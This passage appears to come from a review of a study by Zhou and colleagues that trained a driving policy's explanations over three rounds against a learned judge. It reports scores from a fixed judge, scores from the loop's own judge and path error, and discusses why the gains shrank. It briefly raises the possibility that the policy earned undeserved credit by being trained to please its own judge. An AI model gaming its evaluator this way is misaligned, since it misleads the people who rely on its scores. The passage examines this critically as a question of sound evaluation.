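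Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds. Each began again from the original policy with the same amount of training, so any gain came from the better judge and the training examples it helped to choose. They measured progress with a separate judge that stayed fixed and compared each explanation with a human-written reference. The table also shows the scores from the final judge of the loop, and the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took:

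| Policy | Fixed judge with references | Final judge of the loop | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.6 | 68.1 | 2.139 m |
| Round 1 | 67.3 | 77.5 | 2.177 m |
| Round 2 | 70.6 | 79.6 | 2.139 m |
| Round 3 | 71.6 | 83.1 | 2.117 m |

The gains shrank from 6.7 points to 3.3 and then to 1.0 when scored by the fixed judge, but the loop's own judge put the last gain at 3.5. Zhou and colleagues explain that the loop's judge can give credit for safe decisions that differ from the reference. This is plausible, but the last policy was also trained to score well with that judge, so some of the extra gain may be undeserved.

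The fixed judge is a fairly independent check, although it also helped decide when the loop needed new human input. Its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with people's, and the final test used held-out scenes. The path error, which is independent of both judges, fell by only about 1% over the three rounds. This shows that better explanations brought little improvement in the planned driving. It doesn't show that the explanations failed to improve, because training did not reward the path directly.

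The first two rounds of corrections drew on 433 ordinary and 179 difficult scenes, while the third reused scenes already collected. The third round added the least new material from people and produced the smallest gain, as the sceptical argument predicts. But gains often shrink as a policy approaches the limit of what its size or training data allows, regardless of the judge. A third round with new difficult scenes would have helped to separate these explanations.
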